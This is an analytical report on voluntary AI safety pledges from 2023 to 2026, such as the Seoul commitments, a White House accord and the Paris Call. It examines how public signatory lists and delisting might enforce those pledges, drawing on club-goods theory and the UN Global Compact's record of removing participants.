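# Signatory registries and delisting as enforcement for AI safety commitments

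## Public lists of signatories and what AI companies have signed

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have signed a series of voluntary safety pledges. A government or another host agrees on a text with them, usually around a summit or a White House meeting, and then announces who has signed. The pledges carry no fines. Any force they have comes from publicity, because customers, investors, journalists and officials can see which companies signed and hold them to it.

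A signatory registry is a public list of the organisations that have signed a commitment. A named body, the registrar, keeps the list and decides who is on it. The UN Global Compact, a United Nations scheme for responsible business, has the longest record of removing companies from its registry, and has struck off thousands of participants for failing to report. Most AI pledges have no such registrar, and for some it takes work even to find out who signed.

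### Signing, reporting, fulfilment and verification

The most detailed of the AI pledges came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) lists 16 organisations that agreed to it. Nine are American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two are South Korean (Naver and Samsung Electronics), and two are from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). The other three are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China.

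That announcement is evidence only of signing. Reporting compliance is separate and means submitting the required report on time, whatever it contains. The closest equivalent to a report in the Seoul text is a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Fulfilment means doing what the commitment promises, which at Seoul included testing models for severe risks and keeping those risks under a limit. Verification means someone other than the company has checked.

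In practice, fulfilling a commitment, reporting on it and having it verified do not always happen together. A company can publish a careful framework and then ignore it. Another can test its models thoroughly and publish nothing. An outside auditor can check a company's compliance and give the findings only to its board. A list of names looks the same in all of these cases, so a reader who takes a signature as a sign of good conduct is assuming fulfilment, reporting and verification that the list does not show.

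### Delisting, withdrawal and lists that nobody revises

A registrar can delist a signatory, normally for breaking a rule, or the signatory can withdraw. A company may withdraw for reasons unrelated to misconduct, or because it expects to be delisted. If a registry deletes names without recording who removed them and why, readers cannot tell a delisting from a withdrawal.

Some registrars never revise their lists, except perhaps to add names. A name on such a list shows only what the company agreed to on the day it signed.

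The UK government's official web page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has an update log with two entries. The first records the page's publication on 21 May 2024, and the second, dated 7 February 2025, records the addition of further organisations, which brought the total to 20. The deadline for publishing a safety framework was the summit in France, which opened three days later. The log has no later entries, so it does not show which signatories met the deadline, and it records no removals.

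### Who signed the other pledges

The first of the pledges came in July 2023, when the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven US companies to make their AI products safe before release: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Associated Press reported this in *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). Eight more companies made similar promises that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The Verge already called these commitments an "accord" in *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, and the word can mislead anyone searching for the later White House document.

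Sources use two names for that later document. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describe the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which President Trump posted on Truth Social on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*. But Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, writes that the companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Londono (2026) also uses that name in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

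The Joint Commitment and the accord are almost certainly one text. Duball describes the same White House meeting, the same six companies and the same four points as Mascellino does. Deutscher and Duball quote the same phrase from the document, "robust internal controls". In December the White House's AI task force set deadlines for the four commitments. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes them as deadlines for the Joint Commitment, while Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, describes them as deadlines for the accord. None of these reporters describes two signings.

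The accord has four layers, in Mascellino's account:

- Controls inside the company should monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training and after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls as well.
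- An independent committee of the board should oversee all this and receive the reports of both the internal team and the external auditor.

The accord provides for verification, which is more than the Seoul text requires. But the findings go to the company's own board, and neither Mascellino nor Deutscher mentions any duty to publish them. Deutscher adds that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, so neither their signatures nor a later audit that found those practices in place would show that the accord had changed anything.

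The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed for their companies, as did Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. By December, Stan was listing SpaceX where the September reports had listed xAI. Someone keeping a register would have to decide which legal entity the promise now binds, but no one has that job.

The published lists of signatories to the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 disagree. The Élysée, as host, published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands published it as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and listed nine states and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists a tenth company, Sakana AI, but only six states, leaving out Japan, Sierra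 Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists appeared on 10 November. The Dutch list is official and probably the better guide to who had signed by then, but Sakana AI may have joined separately or later. A registrar would provide one list to consult. The lists agree on the larger absences. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

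The wording of the Paris text varies in strength from clause to clause. Developers of frontier models "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They merely "acknowledge" the risk of safeguards being removed from models whose weights are freely available, and "recognize" the importance of strong internal governance. Unlike the Seoul text, the Paris text does not define frontier AI. Its signatories include Synthesia, which makes video avatars, and Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models, so it is not obvious which of them the developers' commitments apply to.

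It is doubtful whether anybody signed the Dumfries House Principles, which were published on 4 December 2026 and grew out of a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland in September. LaCasse, citing the BBC, wrote of "signatories" that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The Ditchley Foundation published the principles, and its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers instead to "participants" from these companies and Amazon who contributed to them. It also quotes George Osborne of OpenAI, who said "we welcome" the principles. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, likewise conveyed the King's Foundation's thanks to those who attended and contributed. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, states that there is no list of signatories. "Participants"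 is the safer term because the publisher's own wording deserves more weight than a second-hand report.

| Pledge | Signatories | Main promises | Who keeps the list | Reports due | Rule for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven US companies in July, eight more companies in September | AI products that are safe before release | The Biden administration, out of office since January 2025 | No deadline | None |
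| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 organisations, later 20 | A published safety framework; no model above the company's risk threshold | UK government | Framework by the February 2025 summit in France; public updates if the approach changes | None |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an external auditor, a board committee | No keeper announced; Trump posted the signatures | To each company's board; no public report announced | None announced |
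| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Nine companies on the Dutch list, ten by Stanciuc's count; Google and Meta absent | Disclosure of capabilities and risks, support for outside evaluation, shutdown mechanisms | No keeper named; governments published the text | Evaluation findings in a standard format, no date | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | No list; participants from at least six companies | AI that serves people and the environment, prudence at the frontier, human accountability | No list to keep; the Ditchley Foundation published the text | None | None |

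None of the five pledges has a known rule for removing a company (last column). The UK government would have to create grounds and a procedure before it could remove a company from the Seoul list, and the company could fairly object that it had never agreed to either. Duball found that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism for the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

A company can also back away from an earlier promise without withdrawing its signature. Each host starts a new list, so the company can stay on the old one and skip the next. Google and Meta signed the Seoul list and the White House accord but are not on the Paris list. Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere signed at Seoul and Paris but are not part of the accord, which the White House made with six American companies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three. A company may be absent from a list because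 it changed its mind, was not invited or disliked a particular clause, and outsiders cannot tell which from a series of one-off lists. The Paris text cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork for further cooperation but does not record which companies had kept them.

### Two Seoul promises, and who could check them

The Seoul text comes closest to stating duties a registrar could use, and two of its promises show how much such duties can differ. The signatories promised to show how they had met their commitments by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the summit in France. In paragraph IV, they also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

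Anyone with an internet connection can check whether a company has published its safety framework on its website by the deadline. Deciding whether the document counts takes some judgement, since a company could post two vague pages under the right title, but the Seoul text lists what a framework must contain. Paragraph II requires thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, with specific examples and an explanation of how the company chose them. Paragraph III requires the company to set out how it will find and apply mitigations, and paragraph IV requires it to set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. A reader can mark each item as present or missing without any help from the company.

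The second promise is much harder to check. Suppose a company's framework sets the threshold at a model that gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Its staff test a new model, find that it comes close, add filters that block dangerous requests, decide the remaining risk is acceptable, and release it. To establish a breach, an outsider would need to know how capable the model was without the filters, how reliable the filters are, and whether the company's conclusion about the remaining risk was reasonable. Most of that evidence is inside the company, and outsiders see only the framework, the release and perhaps a summary of the tests.

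The wording also makes compliance hard to judge from outside. Under paragraph IV, a company may go ahead only if the remaining risks would stay below the thresholds, but the company itself makes that assessment. Outsiders can't tell an honest mistake in it from a self-serving one. A note to the text states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", without specifying who should be able to do so. It also allows companies to define thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of risk, by safeguards or by the setting in which the model is used. Outsiders can sometimes test a capability once a model is public, but they can't rerun an estimate of risk without the assumptions behind it.

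Development is harder for outsiders to see than deployment. The promise covers both, but a model that a company uses only internally, or decides not to build, may leave no public trace. The thresholds can also change, because the signatories reserved the right to revise their approaches as long as they explain the changes publicly. A company that raises a threshold, publishes its reasons and then releases the model has arguably kept to the letter of the text.

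Some breaches would still come to light. A company might publish test results clearly above its own threshold, outside researchers might break a released model's filters within days, or an employee might speak up. But a registrar could not base a regular review on chance disclosures. With public documents alone, it could remove a signatory for a missing framework but would seldom have grounds to remove one for exceeding a threshold.

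Paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments lets companies withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Companies should still share that information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, meaning the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. None of the first 16 signatories has its headquarters in the United Kingdom, which keeps the list. The UK government can receive the confidential evidence if a company chooses to treat it as a trusted actor, but the commitments give it no right to ask for that evidence.

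## Why being listed or removed could change a company's conduct

The AI pledges carry no fines, so a company that ignores one risks only the loss of the benefit of being listed and any embarrassment that follows its removal. Economists and political scientists have studied such arrangements for decades, mostly in voluntary environmental programmes, and many start from the theory of clubs.

### What members get from a list

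The economist James Buchanan set out the theory of club goods in 1965, for goods that people share with some others but not with everyone. A swimming pool is the usual example. Extra members lower the cost per person, as Essential Scholars' *Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains, but past some point swimmers get in each other's way. Buchanan solved for the best pool size and the best number of members together, since each depends on the other. The pool is a club good because the club can keep non-members out.

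A reputation can also be a club good. *Green Clubs*, a review of voluntary environmental programmes (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), describes how some customers, investors and regulators would favour a cleaner company but cannot see what happens in its factories and have reason to doubt its own claims. If a programme has published rules, they can look for its name instead, which only members may use. One member's use of the name leaves it available to the rest.

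In Buchanan's swimming pool example, members pay a fee and then use the pool. Members of a voluntary programme contribute mainly by meeting its requirements, such as cutting pollution, and much of the benefit goes to outsiders. This means members can shirk, enjoying the reputation without doing the work. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski therefore treat joining and complying as separate decisions, and they expect compliance to depend on whether the programme monitors its members and enforces its rules.

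A reputation is worth less to each company as more companies share it. If everyone belongs, membership no longer distinguishes anyone, as Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, point out. Elliott and Ko, in *My Club Runneth Over*, a study of why the UN Global Compact keeps growing, use this formula for one member's share of the benefit:

B = A/N^r

Here A is the total benefit, N is the number of members, and r, which lies between 0 and 1, is how much members crowd one another. If r were 0, every member would enjoy the whole of A. If it were 1, they would divide A equally. If r were 0.5, as an illustration, the divisor would be the square root of N. Each of 16 members would then get A/4, and each of 10,000 would get A/100. The six signatories of the White House accord would get about A/2.4 each, and the 20 on the Seoul list about A/4.5.

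In practice A can grow with the membership. Potoski and Prakash compare a programme's name to a language, which is more useful the more people speak it, although the gains eventually shrink. If a list grew from 4 members to 16 and its total benefit doubled, each member's share would halve.

Removing a member does little to relieve the crowding. With r = 0.5, removing one member from a list of 16 raises everyone else's share by about 3 per cent, and removing one from a list of 10,000 raises it by 0.005 per cent. The better reason to remove a member who ignores the rules is to protect A. If enough members ignore the rules, outsiders stop trusting the group's name, and the members who kept their word lose too.

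Some benefits of being listed do not shrink as more companies join. Elliott and Ko add a term, O, to the formula to represent value that comes from another institution. Their example is a stock index whose compilers drew on the Global Compact's principles when choosing companies. A government that bought AI systems only from listed companies would create the same kind of benefit.

### When keeping a promise pays

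Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" against shirking: outside audits, disclosure of information, and sanctions. Delisting is a sanction. The short calculation below of when it should work is this report's own simplification and does not appear in the works cited here.

Let V be the value to a company of being on the list, and S the extra loss it suffers if the registrar publicly removes it. Let C be the cost of complying, and q the chance that someone detects a failure and the registrar then removes the company. A company that complies ends up with V − C. A company that shirks has a chance of 1 − q of keeping V, and a chance of q of losing V and suffering S as well. On average it ends up with V − q(V + S). Complying is the better choice when

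C < q(V + S)

V is the difference between being on the list and being off it, so it includes any penalty that outsiders impose on companies that never sign. Potoski and Prakash suggest that such penalties may matter more than rewards. Investors in a chemical company may not react when it joins a programme, yet value it less if it stays out after its competitors have joined. V can also be close to zero, because people who say they care about the environment may leave it to others to reward the companies that protect it.

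C covers only what the company would not have done anyway. If it already planned to test its models, promising to test them adds nothing to C, and the list did not cause the tests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is $10 million and S is $30 million, so that a removed company loses $40 million in all.

| Promise | Who checks | C | q | q(V + S) | Does complying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
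| Publish a yearly report | Anyone | $0.2m | 0.9 | $36m | Yes |
| Test every model thoroughly | Nobody regularly | $8m | 0.05 | $2m | No |
| Test every model thoroughly | An auditor | $8m | 0.5 | $20m | Yes |
| Hold back a risky model for months | Nobody regularly | $100m | 0.05 | $2m | No |
| Hold back a risky model for months | An auditor | $100m | 0.5 | $20m | No |

The yearly report is cheap, and anyone can see if it is missing. The tests cost more, but the company would still run them to avoid removal if an auditor checked. Holding back the model costs more than the company could lose by being removed, so it would release the model even if it were certain to be caught. In the Seoul commitments, publishing a safety framework resembles the yearly report, while the promise not to deploy a model above a risk threshold could require a delay like the one in the last two rows.

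Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm*, note that the Global Compact expels members only for repeatedly failing to submit a report and does not verify what the reports contain. The threat of removal therefore gives a member good reason to file a report every year, which is easy to do, but no reason to change how it treats its workers or handles its waste.

The incentive weakens further if the registrar sometimes removes complying companies by mistake. If this happens with probability f, the condition becomes C < (q − f)(V + S). Acting on weaker evidence may raise q, but it does not strengthen the incentive if f rises by the same amount. This matters for any promise whose breach is hard to establish from outside, because a company that expects to be removed whether or not it complies has little reason to spend money on compliance.

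### Leaving before the registrar acts

If a signatory can withdraw at any time before it is removed, and its withdrawal attracts no attention, it loses V but avoids S, and the condition becomes C < qV. In the example, the audited tests cost $8 million and qV is $5 million, so the company no longer has reason to run them. Raising S to $300 million would make no difference, because the company could still avoid S by withdrawing.

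A company may resign before it is removed. If it can leave freely at any time, it will stay and comply only if C is below V, however good the auditor is. Consider again the company that is supposed to hold back a risky model at a cost of $100 million. If detection is unlikely, it does best to stay on the list and release the model. If an auditor makes public removal likely, it does best to resign and release the model. Better detection in this case makes the list more accurate but does not delay the release.

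Leaving some programmes does have drawbacks for a company. Potoski and Prakash mention equipment and skills that are useful only inside the programme, and customers or campaigners who may punish a company for leaving. They also see a danger in making it hard to leave, since a sponsor could draw companies in and then tighten the rules. Companies that foresee this may never join.

The AI pledges require little investment of that kind. A registrar could make it harder for companies to leave unnoticed by publishing the date of each departure and noting any review under way at the time. Outsiders would then see if a company had left during a review and judge it accordingly.

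Demanding rules can also keep companies from joining. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash describe a tension in every club between attracting members and upholding standards. They also found that the US government's environmental programmes with the most valuable regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members. They trace this to the programmes' design, so a host that offers a bigger reward for signing may not attract more companies.

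### A registrar that cannot spare its members

The probability q depends on whether anyone detects the failure and whether the registrar then acts. If the chance of detection is 0.8 and the chance of action is 0.1, q is only 0.08. If the company is sure that the registrar will never remove it, q is zero no matter how good the auditor is.

A registrar with 10,000 members loses 0.01 per cent of its list when it removes one, but a single company is a sixth of the White House accord's list and a twentieth of the Seoul list. Counting names can understate the loss. Suppose one signatory had built four of the ten most capable models. Removing it would leave those four models outside the commitment, and the registrar would lose its formal hold on the company whose conduct mattered most. The company can work this out too, and may expect a private warning and a new deadline instead of removal. If it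 is right, the threat of removal does not influence it.

Elliott and Ko argue that clubs find it hard to end memberships when members have more power and authority than those running the club, as states do in international organisations. A government that keeps a list of AI companies has legal powers over those based in its country, but the UK government has much less power over the American companies that make up much of the Seoul list.

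One advantage of small lists for enforcement is that a removal makes news. S is probably far larger for one of six famous companies than for one of several thousand obscure ones. A registrar that plans to maintain its list for many years might also accept losing one company to make the others keep their commitments. A host that announces its signatories at a summit and then turns to other work has much less reason to accept that loss.

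A rule that automatically removes a company for missing a deadline can limit the registrar's discretion and leave the company less to bargain over. A registrar could also grade companies, which would let it demote one while keeping it on the list. LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings, has four such levels, from Certified to Platinum.

*Which Firms Leave Multi-stakeholder Initiatives* analyzed delistings from the UN Global Compact, covering all 15,853 active and delisted business participants from 2000 to 2015. Small and medium-sized companies were more likely to leave than larger and publicly traded ones. This fits only loosely with the idea that registrars spare large members. The Compact removes companies for not reporting, so a simpler explanation is that small companies have fewer staff to write reports and less to gain from a UN connection.

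### Learning and peer expectation

The people who designed the Global Compact expected it to work through learning rather than threats. In *The Theory and Practice of Learning Networks*, John Ruggie (2002), who had worked on the Compact as an adviser to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, describes its core as a learning forum. In the plan he sets out, companies submit accounts of how they have put the Compact's principles into practice. UN agencies, businesses, unions and campaign groups discuss these accounts and try to agree on what counts as good practice. The Compact then publishes the results for others to copy.

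Ruggie had practical reasons for leaving out monitoring. He thought the UN General Assembly had almost no chance of adopting a meaningful code, and that an attempt to impose one would unite even progressive business leaders against it. The UN also lacked the staff. One Hong Kong firm used about 250 technicians to inspect the production of $1 billion worth of goods. He calculated that inspecting all US imports of consumer products at that rate would take 55,000 people, more than the UN and its specialised agencies employed.

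He also argued that nobody could yet define some of the principles precisely enough to enforce them. For example, there was no agreement on when a company becomes complicit in someone else's human rights abuses. He thought experience would clarify the principles, and that companies that lagged behind would find their peers' achievements harder to dismiss than an abstract standard. The thresholds in AI safety frameworks are at a similar stage, since each company still defines its own.

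On this norm view, companies break their promises because they have not yet absorbed what others expect of them or do not know how to comply, whereas the incentive view holds that they know what they promised and find it cheaper not to do it. Rasche, Waddock and McIntosh, whom Berliner and Prakash quote, argue that discussion gradually "socializes" companies into new rules and makes them more willing and able to comply. Berliner and Prakash object that advocates of this view offer very little data for it. In *Global Sustainability Governance and the UN Global Compact*, Rasche and Waddock (2014) concede some points to the Compact's critics but reply that several of the critics' claims should be judged in light of its historical and political context.

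Learning and norms both fit into the compliance condition. A company that can copy a working method from a competitor has a lower C. If a company's managers have come to believe that responsible developers comply, the company gains something from complying, M, whether or not anyone is watching. The condition then becomes C − M < q(V + S), so if M is larger than C, the company complies even when q is zero.

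Companies can come to be expected to join. In a variant of their formula, Elliott and Ko add a benefit that stays small while few companies belong, climbs steeply after a tipping point and then levels off. More members would then make it harder to stay out, despite the crowding. But a company can satisfy the pressure to join by signing, without complying with the commitments.

The Compact's managers did not rely on learning alone. In *The Global Compact*, written in 2005 when he was the Compact's executive head, Kell still hoped that leading companies would set examples that became norms. But his office had already abandoned its plan to identify good practice by vetting companies' examples centrally, because it could not compare them across industries and languages. Instead, it asked companies to report publicly and planned to show on its website which had not reported. Kell presents this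 as a remedy for free-riding and also describes procedures, including delisting, for gross violations. These are incentive measures, even if he saw them as protecting a forum for learning.

### What each view predicts

The two views' predictions differ most for expensive conduct that nobody checks. If companies respond only to incentives, members of a programme like the Global Compact should report on time and adopt inexpensive policies, but improve no more than non-members where improvement is costly. If learning and norms work, members should improve more than non-members on costly conduct too. Berliner and Prakash tested the two views on US companies by separating cheap steps, such as starting a recycling programme, from costly ones, such as dealing with hazardous waste.

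A fair test of the two views has to compare how members changed after joining with how similar non-members changed over the same period. A high rate of reporting wouldn't show which view is right, since either view would lead us to expect it. Finding that members behave better than non-members wouldn't be enough either, because responsible companies may be the ones that join, and a new chief executive might sign the pledge and clean up the factories in the same year.

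On the norm view, members should improve more the longer they belong, and more where they meet often, because norms take time and contact to spread. On the incentive view, years of membership should change little unless the cost of complying or the risk of removal changes. *Which Firms Leave Multi-stakeholder Initiatives* found that companies were less likely to leave in countries where the Compact had a local network. Ruggie would expect this, but the finding is about staying on the list, not conduct, and a network that only reminded members of deadlines could have the same effect. The published study also found early adopters less likely to leave, but *A Resource Dependence Perspective on Delistings from the United Nations Global Compact* (2018), a version with the same number of companies, reported the opposite. The early-adopter finding is therefore weak support for either view until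 someone explains the reversal.

A change in enforcement offers a cleaner test of the two views. If the incentive view is right, conduct should improve soon after a registrar introduces audits or begins to remove members, especially among companies with much to lose. The change should matter less if the norm view is right, and it might do harm if companies stopped admitting their problems to one another.

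The incentive view also requires that a registrar's announcement naming a company hurts its share price, sales or contracts, or at least that managers believe it will. If investors and customers ignore the announcement, V and S are small and the threat of removal gives companies little reason to comply, though norms among the companies could still influence their conduct.

On either view, being listed or removed is unlikely to change a company that is determined to shirk while nobody is checking. Ruggie concedes that a learning model has "no direct leverage over determined laggards" and leaves them to legislation and direct social action.

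## The record of UN Global Compact delistings

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. More than 20,000 businesses take part, along with 3,800 other organisations, according to its *Business application handbook*. The list of those that have left is nearly as long, with 20,715 names on the *Delisted Participants* page on 25 June 2026.

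### Missing a report

The Compact's main demand on a business is the Communication on Progress (CoP), an annual public report on what the company has done about the ten principles. The chief executive signs a standard statement of continued support, and the company fills in a questionnaire or uploads a sustainability report. The UN Global Compact's *Policy on Communication on Progress* (2025) sets out the calendar, and the dates for 2026 are the same:

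1. From 1 April to 31 July, companies file their reports on the Compact's website. The Compact lists those that do as "Active".
2. On 1 August, it labels the others "Non-communicating" on their public profiles.
3. Until 31 December, a non-communicating company can become active again by filing late.
4. On 1 January, the Compact delists companies that still have not reported and publishes their names.

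Under the UN Global Compact's *Integrity Measures Policy*, a company loses the right to use the Compact's name and logo as soon as it becomes non-communicating. Delisting also ends any other formal role the company has, such as a seat on an expert group, and the company may forfeit the fees it has paid.

To rejoin, a delisted company must submit a new report and a letter from its chief executive to the UN Secretary-General explaining why the Compact delisted it and what it has corrected. The Compact reviews both, runs its own background check and can ask for proof that the company has paid any outstanding fees. It does not publish the report, so a company can rejoin before the public has seen a new report from it.

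A new member first reports in the year after it joins, and one that joined in the second half of the year can keep that first report private. A parent company's report covers any subsidiaries linked to it on the Compact's system, so they don't have to file their own.

The Compact used to give companies much longer before removing them. In 2008, a company became non-communicating after missing one deadline and "inactive" after missing a second, and the Compact removed it after a year of inactivity. By 2013, the Compact removed companies after two consecutive years without a report. It now removes them five months after a single missed deadline, so a rise in removals over the years need not mean that companies have become worse at reporting. The UN Global Compact's *Frequently Asked Questions* still describe expulsion after two years, and the handbook still allows a non-communicating company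 another year.

The Compact checks mainly that the report is complete. According to the UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide* (2026), the website rejects a questionnaire if a mandatory question is blank, and it checks that some percentages describing the company's board add up to 100. But companies have to enter a figure only if they mark it as "known". The Compact takes no responsibility for the accuracy of the answers. In its answers to common questions, it compares itself to a guide dog rather than a watchdog, and it says in its integrity policy that it lacks "the mandate or resources, to monitor or measure participants' performance".

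The Compact's leaders have defended removals as a way to protect members who take part seriously. When the Compact removed 335 companies from its list of participants in 2006, Mark Moody-Stuart, who chaired its supporting foundation, spoke of protecting the investment that committed companies had made. Kell gave the same reason in 2008. This is the club argument for enforcement, but removing companies that do not report protects the Compact's reputation only from the most visible kind of shirking. The Compact also conceded in its announcement, *Global Compact Delists 335 Companies* (2006), that a company without a report might still be following the principles.

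### The procedure for serious abuse

A separate procedure covers what the integrity policy calls "systematic or egregious abuse" of the Compact's aims and principles. Anyone can send the Compact's office a written complaint about a participant. The office screens out frivolous complaints, then asks the company to send the complainant written comments, copy the office, and report what it does about the problem.

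After that, the office's options are mild. It can mediate, ask one of the Compact's national networks to help, or refer the matter to a UN agency or the Compact's board. It can also tell both sides about the complaint procedure of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, or, in labour cases, about a procedure of the International Labour Organization.

Delisting is the last resort. The office must first consult the board, and either an authorised representative of the company must have admitted the abuse or a court or other competent body must have found the company guilty. A later clause reserves the right to remove a company whose continued listing would harm the Compact's reputation, without repeating the requirement for an admission or a finding. The handbook combines the two clauses into a single ground that requires both reputational harm and an admission or finding, which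 is probably the safer reading.

A company is more likely to be delisted for ignoring a complaint than for denying it. If it refuses to discuss a complaint for two months, the office may label it non-communicating, and under the handbook a year with that label leads to delisting for "failure to engage in dialogue". A company that answers every letter and denies everything can normally stay until a court or another official body rules against it. Few breaches of the Seoul commitments would meet the Compact's test, because it is not in itself an offence for a company to exceed a risk threshold it chose.

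The office also asks everyone involved in a complaint to make no public statement until the matter is resolved or there has been an admission or a finding of guilt. Customers and investors might therefore never learn that a complaint was made, or that it led a company to change something. The office can raise concerns informally, but it should not open a case on its own initiative unless there has already been such an admission or finding.

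According to the handbook, the Compact generally advises a company it has delisted over wrongdoing to wait at least three years before reapplying. The same wait applies to a company that resigns because it can't uphold the principles. But companies state their own reasons for leaving, so one that expects to be delisted could easily avoid the wait by resigning and giving a different reason.

### What the published totals count

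The Compact has published delisting figures since 2006, and some are easy to misread. The October 2006 figure of 335 companies covers a single batch. The Compact marked these companies "inactive", and they could return just by filing a report, although they are called delisted in the announcement's headline.

The UN Global Compact's *630 Companies Delisted as Part of Integrity Measures* (2008) dates the first use of the delisting policy to January 2008, when the Compact removed 394 companies. It had removed another 236 by 25 June. The total of 630 therefore starts in 2008 and excludes the earlier 335. Adding the two figures would probably count some companies twice, since a company that stayed inactive for a year was then due for removal.

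The same running total had reached 1,005 by 6 October 2009, according to Ecotextile News' *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008*. The Compact therefore removed 375 companies in the 15 months after June 2008, fewer than in January 2008 alone, presumably because the first round had cleared a backlog of companies that had been silent for years.

The UN Global Compact expelled 99 companies in the first half of 2013, or 3 per cent of those with a report due (UN Global Compact, 2013). It reported 657 expulsions for 2014. According to Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*, 372 of these companies, or 10 per cent of those with a report due, were expelled in the second half of the year, which leaves 285 for the first half.

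Two outside counts of companies delisted from the Compact are hard to reconcile. PassBlue's *The UN’s Global Compact* (2015) reported in July of that year that the Compact had removed 4,000 companies for not filing reports. Sixteen months later, Rasche (2016), in *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants*, put the number of delisted businesses at 7,500. At its 2014 pace, the Compact would have removed fewer than 900 companies in those months. The higher figure may include companies that resigned, merged or closed. It is also more consistent with the sample in *Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives*, which covers 15,853 active and former business participants up to 2015. The Compact had about 7,500 corporate members in 2013, so if the number was similar in 2015, roughly 8,000 businesses in the sample had already left.

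Rasche wrote about a different group, the Compact's non-business participants. The Compact's monthly bulletin listed 5,332 of them in October 2016 and 2,983 in November. Rasche inferred from the drop of 2,349, or 44 per cent, that the Compact had removed many at once for failing to report. A reporting duty for these organisations took effect at the end of October 2013. They had two years to submit a first report, and those that missed the deadline were classed as non-communicating for a further year before removal. November 2016 was therefore the first month in which the Compact could remove anyone under that rule, which explains the sudden drop.

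The totals from recent years combine these groups. In September 2024 the UN Global Compact counted 16,107 delisted participants and described all of them as removed for failure to report. Not all of them were companies, since the list included charities such as Fair Trade USA. By some point in 2025 the total had reached 19,165, and the UN Global Compact had broadened its description to cover all the reasons in its delisting policy.

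Those reasons include resignation, merger, closure, a parent company's decision to report for its subsidiaries, and failure to pay the annual fee. The Compact also calls a member that resigns "de-listed", and gives the reason as "Participant requested withdrawal". The wider total therefore includes many departures that were not removals by the registrar. It rose by 3,058 between the two dates, a period that included the removals of 1 January 2025, but because the description changed, it is impossible to say how much of the rise came from missed reports.

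The total kept rising under the new description. The UN Global Compact listed 20,671 names in one copy of the page from June 2026 and 20,715 in the copy from June 25.

| Date | Number | Who is counted | Running total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 335 | Companies marked "inactive" for not reporting | No |
| June 2008 | 630 | Companies delisted for not reporting since January 2008 | Yes |
| October 2009 | 1,005 | Companies delisted for not reporting since January 2008 | Yes |
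| First half of 2013 | 99 | Companies delisted for not reporting | No |
| 2014 | 657 | Companies delisted for not reporting | No |
| November 2016 | About 2,300 | Non-business participants, apparently for not reporting | No |
| September 2024 | 16,107 | Companies and others, described as removed for not reporting | Yes |
| June 2026 | 20,671 | Companies and others, for any reason | Yes |

The Compact has grown despite these removals, from 4,619 business members in June 2008 to more than 20,000 now. Moody-Stuart had warned in 2006 that stricter enforcement could lower the number of members. In the first half of 2008, 701 companies joined, while the Compact was removing 630. In the first half of 2013, 646 joined and 99 were expelled.

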